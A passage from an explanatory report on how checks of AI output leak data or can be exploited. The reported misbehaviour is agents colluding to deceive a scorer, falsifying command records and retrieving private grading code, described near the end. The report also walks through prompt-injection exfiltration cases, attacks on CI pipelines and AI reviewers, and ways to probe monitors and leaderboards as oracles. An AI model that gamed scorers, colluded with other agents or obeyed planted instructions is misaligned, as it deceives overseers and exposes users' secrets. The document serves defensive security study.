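| Local list of dangerous addresses | Whether the address is known to be dangerous | Nobody outside |
| Hash-prefix lookup | The same | The list's provider, which sees a few bytes of a fingerprint |
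| Independent index | Whether the exact address was already public | Whoever runs the index |

A local list of dangerous addresses is the most private, because the computer downloads the whole list and searches it without contacting anyone. The list can be large and is always somewhat out of date. A hash-prefix lookup, which Google's Safe Browsing service made common in web browsers, needs less storage. The browser keeps only the first four bytes of the hash, or fingerprint, of each dangerous address. If a new address's fingerprint starts with one of these, the browser sends those four bytes to the provider. The provider returns every full fingerprint that begins with them, and the browser compares these with the new address's full fingerprint.

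Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so many addresses share each one and the provider generally can't tell which address the browser is checking. This protection is weak if the provider can guess most of the address. Suppose an address ends in a four-digit PIN and the provider knows the rest. It can compute the fingerprints for all 10,000 possible PINs and see which one starts with the four bytes it received. The chance that any wrong PIN also matches is only about 1 in 430,000. However, the browser sends the bytes only after a match in its local list. With a million entries, a new address would match by accident about once in 4,300 lookups.

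Both methods look for known dangers, which is their larger problem for checking an AI system's output. An address that a manipulated agent has just written isn't on any list of dangers, so the check would pass it and the agent would open it. Such lists can still block known malware sites, but to stop a leak, the check has to reject any address that isn't on a list of known addresses, as with OpenAI's index.

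Whoever runs the index sees the whole address, including any secret in it. This adds little risk when OpenAI checks an address from a conversation on its own servers. A company that sent the same lookup to an outside provider would give the secret to that provider, as the users of urlscan.io did. Whoever runs the index also has to avoid adding addresses just because someone looked them up. Otherwise, an address containing a secret would fail the first check but pass the next one.

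Some operators can avoid outside lookups. A shop's chatbot may only need to link to a few hundred of the shop's own pages, and its developer can store those exact addresses in a local list. A general assistant needs far more addresses than most operators could store.

### What the choice of address reveals

Requiring an address to exactly match an approved one keeps an attacker from putting new data into it. But the agent still chooses which approved address to open, and its choice can depend on a secret. If the attacker can see visits to *k* approved addresses, each request can carry up to log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, or five bits for 32 addresses.

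Radware, a security company, demonstrated this problem in ChatGPT before OpenAI published its account of the index. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI had responded to an earlier attack by restricting ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them. The new attack supplied the addresses in advance and leaked data through which ones the agent chose to open. Radware's *ZombieAgent* lists Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub among the connected services that could leak data. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reports that Radware told OpenAI about the flaw in September 2025 and that OpenAI released a fix on December 16. Radware made the flaw public in January 2026.

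Rehberger notes that the index has the same limit if an attacker's pages are in it, and that OpenAI acknowledges this in its paper. Anthropic had the same problem with Claude's tool for fetching web pages, which could open only addresses that the user had entered, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had used the last of these permissions to learn a user's name, home city and employer from the links that Claude followed. Anthropic removed that permission.

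Rehberger proposes two remedies. The system could cache each page, keeping a copy for a few minutes and reusing it if the agent requests the page again, so that the site's owner sees only the first request. Or the system could forbid the agent to visit the same address twice in a session. He also notes that requests sometimes arrive out of order, which makes them harder to interpret.

A rule against repeating an address works better against longer leaks, because the agent eventually runs out of addresses. Ten requests among 32 addresses can carry up to 50 bits, and the rule lowers that limit only to about 48. If the attacker also can't tell the order of the requests, the limit falls to about 26 bits, which is still more than the 13.3 bits of a four-digit PIN. However, an attacker with more pages in the index gives the agent more addresses to choose from.

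A limit on the number of requests restricts both short and long leaks. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) found that ChatGPT at the time would open at most ten addresses per prompt, so one prompt could leak only a small amount. As with verdicts, the limit has to cover requests from every session in which the secret stays the same. It also hinders legitimate research tasks, which may require an agent to read dozens of pages.

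OpenAI now offers a stricter option called Lockdown Mode, which became available to ordinary users in June 2026. It limits outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker, but hidden instructions in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still affect the answer. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode for people at higher risk and accepts that it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison likes the design but infers from its existence that the default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

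### Displaying an answer before the check is complete

Even a good check fails if it runs too late. Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still generating it. If the software checks or cleans only the finished text, the browser may already have loaded an image from the first paragraph. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind, since fixed, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The browser displayed an image and sent a request before the software had made the answer harmless.

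To prevent this, the software has to check each address before the browser loads it. OpenAI's url_safe did this for images, and the web app waited for the result of each check while the text continued to appear. Rehberger suspected that OpenAI put the check in the app for speed. Because the check was there, every app needed its own version, and the iPhone and Mac apps at first had none. He thought a check on OpenAI's servers would be better because it would protect all the apps at once, although it might delay the answer.

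## Validators that load what the output names

A link checker has to contact websites to find out whether links work. Checking a file's structure doesn't require this, but some tools that do it still contact websites because the file can give an address where the tool should look up the rules.

### Schemas and where they come from

Programs often exchange data in JSON, a text format made up of named fields and their values. A schema describes what a particular kind of JSON file should contain. A schema for delivery orders might require a whole number in a field called "quantity" and a value from a fixed list in one called "country". A validator compares the file with the schema and reports the mismatches. Developers validate AI output this way because a model may leave out a field, or write "three" where the next program needs a 3.

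Code editors validate files while programmers work on them. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's widely used editor, checks JSON files against a schema, underlines mismatches in red, and uses the schema to suggest values and explain fields. It can take the schema from an extension, the user's settings, a file in the project, or a web address written in the JSON file itself.

A validator that already has the schema only compares the file with it, so nobody outside can tell that the check took place. If the file supplies the schema's address, whoever wrote the file decides which server the validator contacts and what text the request contains. Developers can separate this download from the rest of the validator's work. According to the readme of one JSON validation server on npm, a registry of JavaScript software, the server uses the network and the disk only to load schemas and otherwise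 relies on the documents and settings that the editor passes to it.

The JSON Schema specification doesn't call for automatic downloads. In its 2020-12 version, a schema's address only identifies it, and the schema need not be available there. The schemas a program will use are supposed to be known in advance. According to VS Code's documentation, naming a schema inside an ordinary data file is the editor's own convention, not part of the specification. The editor's developers chose to have it download whatever schema a file named because this was convenient for programmers.

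### The remote-schema leak in AI code editors

In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a collection of more than 30 flaws in AI programming tools. Twenty-four had identifiers in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The Hacker News (2025) describes one group of attacks in which a prompt injection led a code editor's AI agent to read a sensitive file and then write a JSON file that named a schema on the attacker's site. When the editor requested the schema, the request carried the sensitive data to that site.

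As with a link checker, the agent needed no web access of its own, and the data had left before the validator finished checking the reply. The editor sent the request without asking, so a user who had approved the new file had not agreed to the request.

The Hacker News lists six products in this group.

| Product | CVE number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | CVE-2025-49150 | Turned off schema downloads by default |
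| Roo Code | CVE-2025-53097 | Made the agent's search tool obey the setting that limits it to the project |
| JetBrains Junie | CVE-2025-58335 | Fixed a leak through the agent's project search |
| GitHub Copilot | None | None listed |
| Kiro | None | None listed |
| Claude Code | None listed | Added a security warning |

Only three of the 24 CVE numbers therefore belong to this group. In some of the other flaws, the agent changed the editor's settings so that the editor ran an attacker's program.

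The attack has two steps, reading the secret and sending it, and the vendors didn't all fix the same one. Cursor fixed the sending step. Versions before 0.51.0 downloaded schemas by default without asking for confirmation, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-49150 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. In Roo Code, the fix was to the reading step. Its search tool had ignored a setting meant to keep the agent from reading files outside the current project, and version 3.20.3 corrected this. NVD's *CVE-2025-53097 Detail* describes the fix as a way to reduce the damage from a successful attack and mentions no change to schema downloads, which VS Code allowed by default. A password stored inside the project could presumably still have been leaked through such a download. The public record for Junie, published by GCVE (2025), mentions the project search but not schemas,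 so someone searching such records for leaks through validators would not find it.

### What the repairs cost

Cursor's repair made editing harder for ordinary programmers. In the forum thread *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a user complained that suggestions and explanations had disappeared even for very common configuration files, whose schemas the editor had been getting from the web. By then VS Code had added a list of trusted sites for schemas, but Cursor had not. In a feature request, *Add setting json.schemaDownload.trustedDomains*, the same user called the choice between editing help and security a dilemma.

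A member of the Cursor team suggested keeping downloads off except in trusted projects. The user pointed out that a manipulated agent in a trusted project could still read files elsewhere on the computer and send them out. The team member agreed that the workaround was not a full security control and said the proper solution was a list of permitted sites, but could not say when one would be available.

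As with link checks, such a list protects users only if it excludes everything else by default. neoclide's *coc-json*, an extension that brings VS Code's JSON validator to the text editors Vim and Neovim, has a setting with the same name as VS Code's list, but in coc-json the validator trusts every site until the user blocks it.

The software also has to match addresses against the list correctly. VS Code has a separate list of trusted sites for links, and FreeBSD's *vscode -- security feature bypass vulnerability* (2025) reports that versions up to 1.100.0 could wrongly accept a specially written address because of how they handled wildcards. A manipulated AI model could then have fetched the address without the user's confirmation. Unlike web pages in general, the schemas a project needs are usually few and change slowly, so the editor's developers could include copies of the common ones.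 The editor would then need no list of sites for those schemas, although the copies would sometimes be out of date.

### XML external entities

XML, an older format than JSON, had the same problem more than twenty years ago. An XML document can begin with a document type definition, an early kind of schema, or give an address where the parser can find one. The document can also define entities, which are short names that the parser replaces with longer text. The text of an external entity comes from a file on the parser's computer or from a web address.

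In October 2002, Gregory Steuck described on the security mailing list Bugtraq how an attacker could exploit this in programs that accept XML from strangers. The attacker could send a document that made the parser insert a private file from the server, and could read the file if the application returned that part of the document. The attacker could also make the parser contact other computers, including ones that only the server could reach. Security specialists call this an XML external entity (XXE) attack.

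An XML parser could carry out both halves of the attack, reading the secret file and making the request. In the AI editors, the agent read the file and the validator sent the data. Each did something its developers had intended, so an engineer reviewing them separately might have approved both.

Automatic downloads also caused trouble without an attacker. In 2008, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the XML standard, reported that its servers were receiving up to 130 million requests a day for document type definitions and related files. The files almost never changed, but programs kept downloading them because the addresses appeared at the top of ordinary web pages, mainly as names. The W3C asked developers to keep local copies.

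For years, the main defense against XXE was advising application developers to turn the feature off. OWASP, a web security foundation, still ranked XXE fourth in its 2017 list of the most serious risks to web applications. Parser developers gradually changed the defaults instead. The C library libxml2, which many other programs use, stopped loading external entities by default in version 2.9, released in 2012. Microsoft made a similar change in .NET Framework 4.5.2, and Python's developers did so for one of the language's standard parsers in version 3.7.1, in 2018. Documents that need outside material now don't load completely until someone turns the feature on, but developers notice that problem quickly, whereas an unwanted request may go unnoticed for years.

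Cursor made the same kind of change when it turned off schema downloads. This change came much sooner after the discovery than the XML parser changes did, but the editors had inherited a default that had already proved unsafe in XML.

### What validators put in their error messages

A validator that never uses the network can still leak data through its verdicts. In the attack on XML Encryption, a parser's error was useful to the attacker even though it gave no details. Many validators give detailed errors to help people find mistakes.

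By default, error messages from Pydantic, a popular Python library for validating data, include the name of the field that failed, the rule it broke and the value it contained. If an AI system has put a patient's diagnosis in a field meant for a date, the error message repeats the diagnosis. The message may then go to the user's screen, a log, or an outside company that collects error reports, where people who weren't allowed to see the output may be able to read the diagnosis.

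Pydantic's `hide_input_in_errors` option leaves the rejected value out of the printed message. Programs can also request the errors as structured data, where a developer has to exclude the values separately. Even with the values hidden, if the schema forbids extra fields, the error includes the name of any extra field, and the AI system chose that name. An error about a fixed list of values normally includes the permitted values as well. If a field accepts only the names of a company's 500 customers, an outsider learns from a plain rejection only that one guess was wrong, but an error that lists the permitted values reveals all 500 names.

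Validators differ in what their error messages reveal by default. Ajv, a widely used JSON validator for JavaScript, includes the rejected data in its errors only if a developer asks for it. Servers that use GraphQL, a language for requesting data, often respond to a misspelled field name by suggesting similar names that exist. Many operators disable the feature that lists all the fields, but an outsider can rebuild much of the list by trying likely words and collecting the suggestions. Apollo Server, a common GraphQL program, has a setting that removes the suggestions.

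Hiding these details makes faults harder to repair. A developer who sees only "Invalid date" can't tell whether the model wrote the month first, used words or put something else in the field. The developer may have to reproduce the failure, which can be difficult because the model may generate a different output next time. One compromise is to keep the full message in a restricted log and show outsiders only a reference number. The log then contains secrets too and needs the same protection as the original data.

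### Retry loops

When a model's output fails validation, the surrounding software often sends the error back to the model and prompts it to try again. Pydantic AI, a Python agent framework from the developers of Pydantic, does this for both final answers and requests to use tools. The Python library Instructor and Guardrails AI's software offer similar loops. A model can often correct a missing field or a wrong type once it has the error.

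The error message becomes part of the model's context. If the validator compared the output with private data, such as the customer list, the message gives the model information it didn't have before. An attacker who can influence the model may then be able to extract that information through a later answer or web request. A message that only repeats the model's rejected output usually adds nothing, since the model already has it.

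Error messages can also carry untrusted text into a part of a system that is meant to exclude it. In designs like FIDES, the model that reads untrusted text may return only values of a restricted type. If an attacker manipulates it into writing a paragraph of instructions instead, the validator rejects the paragraph. But if the validator's error quotes the paragraph and the software passes the error to the main model, the main model receives the instructions anyway. To prevent this, the software has to return a fixed message or send the error only to the model that wrote the rejected output.

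An outsider who never sees an error may still notice retries, because each one takes time. If the software allows three attempts and the outsider can tell how many it used, the outsider can distinguish four outcomes, which are success on the first, second or third attempt, or failure. This can reveal up to two bits, while a pass-or-fail verdict alone reveals at most one. Retries can also repeat side effects. A validator that downloads the schema named in each attempt can send up to three requests for a single answer.

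None of the remote-schema attacks needed a retry loop, and the risks of retry loops are inferred from how the loops work, not from reported thefts. Developers can reduce these risks with little effort. The software can tell the model where the error is and give a general rule, such as "field 3 must be a whole number", without including rejected values or private alternatives. This is enough to correct most formatting errors. It helps less when the model has to choose a name from a private list, because the model needs to know which names are valid. The developer then has to decide whether the model should have the list.

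## Checks that run the output

Link checkers and validators treat an AI system's output as data, even when they contact an address in it. If the output is a program, the usual check is to run it, which lets the program control what the computer does.

### Why testing code means giving it control

Suppose an AI assistant writes a function that sorts a list of customers. The obvious test is to give the function a list and compare the result with the correct order. To do this, the computer has to run the function, including any instruction that sends the list to a stranger's server. A function with such an instruction can still return the right order and pass the test.

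Reading the code first helps, but it can't replace running it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. Henry Rice later extended the result to almost every question about what a program computes. People can still understand many ordinary programs by reading them, but they also miss mistakes that a quick test would find.

Software teams run tests automatically, a practice called continuous integration. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, people propose a change by submitting a "pull request", and a service called GitHub Actions can then build and test the changed program. Anyone can usually submit a pull request to a public project, so these checks may run a stranger's code. A coding agent's pull requests start the same checks, and a prompt injection may have influenced what the agent wrote.

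Some tools that seem only to read code also execute it. A linter looks for likely mistakes and untidy style in a program without running it. But many linters load extensions that add rules, and these extensions are programs that the linter runs. If the project's settings file names the extensions, the project's author chooses what the linter runs, much as the author of a JSON file could choose which server a code editor contacted. The settings file for ESLint, a popular JavaScript linter, is normally a small JavaScript program.

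Building a project can also run submitted code. A project written in Rust can include a script that runs before the rest of the project compiles, and package installers may run setup steps for the libraries they install. The Python testing tool pytest executes each test file just to find out which tests it contains. An operator who turns off the tests but keeps the linter and the build may still be running submitted code.

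### What a test process can reach

Programs often receive passwords and keys through environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Unless a developer prevents it, a program passes copies of these variables to any other program it starts. A linter can therefore receive the database password of the service that launched it, even though it doesn't need it.

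Test processes usually have network access because they need to download libraries. They often save these libraries in a cache that later jobs also use, so the same files aren't downloaded every time. Submitted code can use the network to send data out immediately, and it may be able to use the cache to send data out later.

The tested code can often access its own test report as well, because testing tools commonly run in the same process, or at least on the same machine. The code may be able to change the recorded results or end the run early in a way that counts as success, and where it can, a pass is weak evidence that the code works.

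Code under test can leak data even without network access, because many services show the full test log to whoever submitted the code. Anything the code prints appears in that log, so if the test process has access to a secret, it could leak an entire password in one line.

### The linter inside CodeRabbit

CodeRabbit is an AI tool that reviews pull requests and posts comments on them. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025), published in August 2025, describes how researchers at Kudelski Security broke into CodeRabbit's production server that January. CodeRabbit used language models and dozens of conventional tools to analyze submitted code. One of these tools was RuboCop, a Ruby linter that can load extensions. Amiet signed up for a free trial and submitted a pull request containing an extension. CodeRabbit's server ran the extension, which sent the server's environment variables to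 Amiet.

The variables included keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, a database password, and the private key that identified CodeRabbit to GitHub. Customers had given CodeRabbit permission to read and change their code, so anyone with that key could have copied private projects or put malware in published ones. Amiet puts the number of exposed projects at one million, the figure on CodeRabbit's website, but notes that it probably included projects hosted outside GitHub. CodeRabbit had over 80,000 installations on GitHub, each covering one or more projects. Amiet looked up a few of them to confirm that the key worked, then stopped.

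CodeRabbit's AI reviewer posted a comment correctly warning of a critical security risk, but the server ran the code anyway because the linter didn't depend on the reviewer's verdict.

CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) describes the fix. The company disabled RuboCop within an hour of receiving the report and replaced all the relevant keys and passwords within three hours. Within 12 hours, it had moved RuboCop into the sandbox where its other tools already ran. An audit found nothing else outside the sandbox, and the company added automatic checks to prevent anyone from deploying a service outside it. CodeRabbit found no evidence of malicious activity or access to customer data.

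The company already had a suitable rule, but one tool didn't follow it. Amiet considers it practically impossible to stop dozens of tools that keep changing from ever running submitted code. It is safer to assume that any of them might, so the environment they run in matters more than their intended purpose.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

About a year later, an attacker exploited a similar weakness in public projects. Between February 21 and March 2, 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw submitted pull requests to at least seven projects. The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" powered by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. In *hackerbot-claw*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, Sharma (2026) accepts that the account was autonomous, but Cohen (2026) says in *Hackerbot-Claw* that a person may have been partly in control.

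GitHub can run checks on an outsider's pull request with limited permissions or with the project's own permissions and secrets. The second option is convenient for jobs such as labelling pull requests, but dangerous if the job also runs the submitted code. Most of the targets used the second option, and some also let any GitHub user start a check by posting a comment.

| Project | What the attacker controlled | Result |
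|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of software | The program that checked quality | Code ran; attacker stole an access token |
| Akri, a cloud-computing tool | A script that updated version numbers | Code ran |
| Trivy, a security scanner | A set-up step | Code ran; attacker stole a token and took over the project |
| Microsoft's AI Discovery Agent | The name of a branch, or separate line of work | Code probably ran |
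| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | File names | Code probably ran |
| RustPython, a version of Python | The name of a branch | Command started but failed |
| Ambient Code's platform | Instructions for an AI reviewer | Reviewer refused |

Sharma gives three different totals for the successful attacks: at least four, five, and at least six of the seven. Sharma's evidence confirms three, at awesome-go, Akri and Trivy. The attacks on Microsoft and Datadog probably succeeded, since steps that should have been almost instant took about two and a half minutes. Cohen leaves out RustPython and also lists three confirmed and two unconfirmed cases.

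An access token is a credential that lets a program act on GitHub without a password. The token from awesome-go would have let the attacker change the project's code, but Sharma reports that the project remained intact. The theft from Trivy was much more serious. Nineteen minutes after the check ran, the attacker used the stolen token to change the project directly, then made it private, deleted years of releases and published a malicious version of Trivy's extension for code editors. According to Cohen, the extension launched AI coding assistants on developers' computers to collect credentials.

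Aqua Security, which makes the scanner Trivy, replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some of them. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (Aqua Security, 2026) describes how an attacker used the remaining access on March 19 to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for the component that runs Trivy in GitHub Actions, so projects that relied on those labels started running the attacker's code without changing anything. The malicious component was available for about 12 hours. On March 22, the attacker got back in and published more malicious versions.

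The malicious component collected passwords and keys before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. They had installed Trivy to check their own software, often in jobs with access to valuable credentials. A weakness in one project's checks had turned a security check used by thousands of organizations into a way to steal their secrets.

The malware contained a label attributing it to TeamPCP, a known criminal group. Aqua Security considers this attribution plausible but warns that the label could be false. The label also doesn't establish who ran the hackerbot-claw account.

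*Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, recommends never running an outsider's code in a job with special permissions. It also advises projects to separate testing from publishing, limit tokens to reading wherever possible, and have a maintainer approve an outsider's change before any checks run. Requiring approval delays honest contributors and takes up maintainers' time, which automatic tests are meant to save. Datadog's developers adopted some of these measures within nine hours of the attack, limiting who could start the check and what its token could do.

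### The reviewer that refused

At Ambient Code, the attacker tried to manipulate an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Code, which read a file of instructions in the project before each review. The attacker's first pull request replaced those instructions with new ones telling the reviewer to change the project and post a false approval. A second disguised similar instructions as ordinary review guidelines. Sharma reports that the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognized both attempts, refused to follow the instructions and warned the maintainers not to accept the changes.

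Sharma calls this the only defense that worked. But the project had also restricted the reviewer to a few actions, such as reading pull requests and posting comments. If the model had followed the instructions, it could have posted the false approval but not changed the code. Two refusals are also weak evidence of how often a model would miss such an attack.

The attack on Ambient Code could work only if the model complied, so the model's refusal stopped it. At CodeRabbit, the linter ran the malicious code regardless of what the model concluded. A reviewer that recognizes an attack can protect a project only if nothing else acts on the submission first.

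### Shared caches

Withholding secrets from test jobs helps, but it isn't enough if those jobs share a cache with trusted ones. The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* (2026), demonstrated this in the project behind Angular, Google's framework for building web applications. In December 2025, Khan found a test job that an outsider could use to run commands. The job had no secrets and its token could only read public code, so by itself it gave an attacker almost nothing.

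However, the test job could write to a cache of downloaded libraries. A scheduled job that updated the project's libraries loaded files from the same cache and had a valuable token. Khan used the test job to replace some of the cached files. When the scheduled job next ran, it loaded the altered files, which sent its token to Khan. The token was never in the test job, so someone examining only that job's permissions would have concluded that it had nothing to leak.

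The token belonged to an automated account that couldn't change Angular's main code directly. Khan argued that an attacker could use the token to alter one of the account's proposed updates after a maintainer had approved it, because the approval would remain valid. Khan didn't carry out that part of the attack. Google accepted the argument, classed the flaw as a possible compromise of a flagship project and paid a $31,337 reward. The faulty job was a day old when Khan reported it, and Google disabled it the next day.

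According to Khan, until about 2024 most developers thought test jobs were safe if they had no secrets. But an operator also has to keep these jobs from writing to any cache that a trusted job reads. Separate caches make builds slower because each kind of job has to download its own copies of the libraries. The operator also has to protect trusted jobs from anything else a test job leaves behind, such as a finished program that a publishing job later picks up.

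### Hidden tests as an oracle

A test job can also leak hidden tests. Developers often hide some tests from the code's author, because a program could pass visible tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem. But if that author can submit new versions and see the results, each result reveals something about the hidden answers.

Suppose a hidden test consists of 20 yes-or-no questions, and a program's author has the questions but not the answers. If the checker reports the result for each question, a program that always answers "yes" reveals all 20 answers in one submission. If it reports only the number of correct answers, the author can work out all 20 in 20 submissions by changing one answer at a time. If it reports only whether all 20 are correct, the author may have to try about a million combinations. Each submission can reveal at most 20 bits in the first case,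 4.4 in the second and one in the third.

Organizers of machine-learning competitions studied this problem well before AI agents started writing and submitting code. On the competition site Kaggle, contestants typically predict hidden labels, such as whether a scan shows a tumor. A public leaderboard shows each contestant's score on some of the labels, while the final ranking depends on other labels.

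In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described how a contestant could raise a public score without studying the data. The contestant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50 percent, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept set matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 10,000 yes-or-no labels, 1,000 random submissions would produce a combined score of about 57 percent. The combined guesses would still be right only half the time on other labels.

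More detailed scores can reveal the labels themselves. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017), Jacob Whitehill exploited a score that depended on how confident each prediction was. He chose the confidence levels so that he could infer several labels from each score. He got a perfect score in the first stage of a cancer-screening competition and placed fourth among 848 contestants, without training a model for the task.

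Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only when it is clearly better than the best one so far. If *s<sub>t</sub>* is the actual score of submission *t*, *B<sub>t−1</sub>* is the score currently shown, and *η* is a fixed step, then the leaderboard shows

*B<sub>t</sub>* = *s<sub>t</sub>* rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*, if *s<sub>t</sub>* > *B<sub>t−1</sub>* + *η*,

and otherwise *B<sub>t</sub>* = *B<sub>t−1</sub>*, so the display doesn't change.

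With 10,000 labels, most random submissions score within half a percentage point of 50 percent. If the step is one point and the leaderboard already shows 50 percent, only about one random submission in 44 changes the displayed score. Once it shows 51 percent, only about one in 32,000 does. So the contestant can no longer tell which guesses were slightly better than chance. Exact scores for 1,000 submissions could carry up to 13,300 bits in total, while the Ladder's displayed scores could carry at most about 480.

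Blum and Hardt proved that the displayed score stays close to the true performance of the best submission so far, even if the contestant adapts each submission to earlier results. For *k* submissions and *n* labels, the error is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>, which grows very slowly with *k*. The drawback is that honest contestants can't see whether a small change helped. As with other limits on queries, an attacker with several accounts can learn more.

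*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence that contestants had substantially adapted to the labels used for the public rankings. But most contestants were trying to build good models, and Kaggle limits daily submissions. An AI agent that can submit thousands of versions, and whose training rewards higher scores, may behave differently.

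Some agents have tried to attack the scoring system. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged ways to deceive a security test's automated scorer, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The report adds that about 7 percent of the transcripts METR's investigators examined contained falsified command records. OpenAI reported that on July 19 agents broke into some of its research systems, and an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) adds that they retrieved private grading code.

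If submitted code can reach the scorer, it may be able to copy the hidden answers or change its own score. The Ladder can't prevent this, because it limits only what the scores reveal. The scorer therefore has to run where the code can't reach it, and accept nothing from the code except its answers.

### Reading code without running it

An operator could avoid many of these dangers by having software read submitted code without running it. Some scanners work this way on agent skills, which are packages of instructions and programs that people add to AI agents. In *PyCache Trap*, Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested seven skill scanners in October and found that none recognized harmful behavior that was absent from the readable code and appeared only when the package ran.

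## Does the lesson of cryptography carry over to AI monitors?

A monitor that only reads an AI system's output, without running it or contacting anyone, can still leak data through its verdicts, as the validity checks in encryption software did. An attack on such an oracle needs four things:

1. The attacker can influence what the monitor checks.
2. The result depends on a secret.
3. The attacker can observe the result or some effect of it.
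4. The attacker can repeat the process.

Bleichenbacher's attack on SSL servers met all four conditions. An attacker could submit any ciphertext, the server's reply depended on the decrypted message, the attacker saw the reply, and the server allowed a million attempts. An AI monitor that meets the same conditions leaks for the same reason. The first three conditions are enough for a small leak, and repeated attempts make it larger.

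### Influence over the output

An attacker who sends ciphertexts to a server chooses every bit of them. An attacker testing an AI monitor usually has to get a model to write the text, and the model may refuse or may reword the text so much that the test fails. This makes the attack harder, but often not by much. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues got most of the models they tested to write out a protected code exactly. An attacker with less control over the text needs more attempts.

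Designers can weaken the attacker's influence by limiting what the monitor reads. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that approves or rejects each action the browser's AI agent proposes. The critic receives a description of the action but no raw web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. The page can still affect which actions the agent proposes.

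### Dependence on a secret

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which analyzes when people can rely on AI systems, points out that a guard has to make the same decision in any two situations that look the same to it. So a monitor's verdict can't reveal a secret if changing the secret changes nothing that the monitor receives.

As Suto argued, a monitor that is never shown the secrets can still leak information about them, because the output it reads may depend on them. Withholding the secrets is enough if the monitor judges each request before the agent opens any private data.

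Whether a program fails can also reveal secret data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) examines a Google DeepMind design for protecting agents against prompt injection. The paper warns that a program leaks one bit per run if it fails only when a secret meets some condition. It recommends returning successes and failures in the same form and after the same delay.

### Observing the result

Many monitors send their verdicts only to the company that runs them. This is a strong defense if the company merely stores the verdicts for later study. But a monitor that blocks replies has effects that users can see even without a "blocked" message. They get no answer or a different one, or wait longer while the system tries again.

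When a TLS server receives a badly padded secret, it substitutes a random value, which hides the failure because the real secret is also random. To hide a block in the same way, a monitor would have to replace the blocked reply with one that looked just as genuine. If the question was about a bank balance, the system would have to invent a figure, and an honest customer might rely on it if the monitor had blocked the real reply by mistake.

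### Repeating the question

A language-model monitor may give different verdicts on the same output, which could make it hard to use as an oracle. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) provides some support for this idea. It tested adding random noise to the Ladder, the leaderboard that shows only clear improvements. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√*n*, where *n* is the number of hidden labels, mostly neutralized a majority-vote attack that otherwise worked well.

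For 10,000 labels, that is three percentage points. Random submissions typically differ by only about half a point, so the noise hid the differences the attack relied on. The same noise would do little to hide a secret that raises a monitor's refusal rate from zero to 50 percent. Randomness can also help an attacker, because a monitor that blocks an action once may allow it the next time. Willison distrusts AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are not deterministic.

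Rate limits are more effective against slow attacks. Recovering private keys from an output filter took at least 338,000 queries per key on average, so with a limit of 300 queries a day, each key would take about three years. Operators also have time to notice a slow attack. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their methods, and advises operators to investigate failed tool calls as possible early signs of an attack.

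However, an attacker who can halve the possibilities with each query needs only 14 queries to find a four-digit PIN. Detailed verdicts can also make a query limit much less effective. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that rank models on several criteria. With a fixed number of criteria, the hidden test has to grow in proportion to log *k* to keep the best scores accurate over *k* submissions. If the number of criteria also grows in proportion to log *k*, the test may have to grow in proportion to √*k*. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by about 32.

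Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks, using 2,048 submissions for one and 32,768 for each of the others. The attacker's entry came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95 percent of trials when the leaderboard showed separate scores for each task, and in 49 percent when it showed only new overall records. A monitor that gives a separate score for each kind of hazard provides similar extra detail, although these experiments tested benchmarks rather than monitors.

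Changing the secret makes the attacker's partial knowledge of the old one useless. Suppose a monitor reveals at most one bit per query about a random 128-bit access key, and the operator replaces the key every 100 queries. The attacker's chance of guessing the current key in one attempt is then at most 1 in 2<sup>28</sup>, or about 1 in 268 million. This defense doesn't work for information that can't be changed, such as a diagnosis or the contents of an email already sent.

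How long a secret lasts also matters in cryptography. *Reaction Attacks Against Several Public-Key Cryptosystems* (Hall, Goldberg and Schneier, 1999) describes attacks that work by watching how the owner of a key reacts to altered messages. Against one system, the attacker has to start again for each message, but against another the attacker recovers the private key, which decrypts every message encrypted for that owner.

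### One request can be enough

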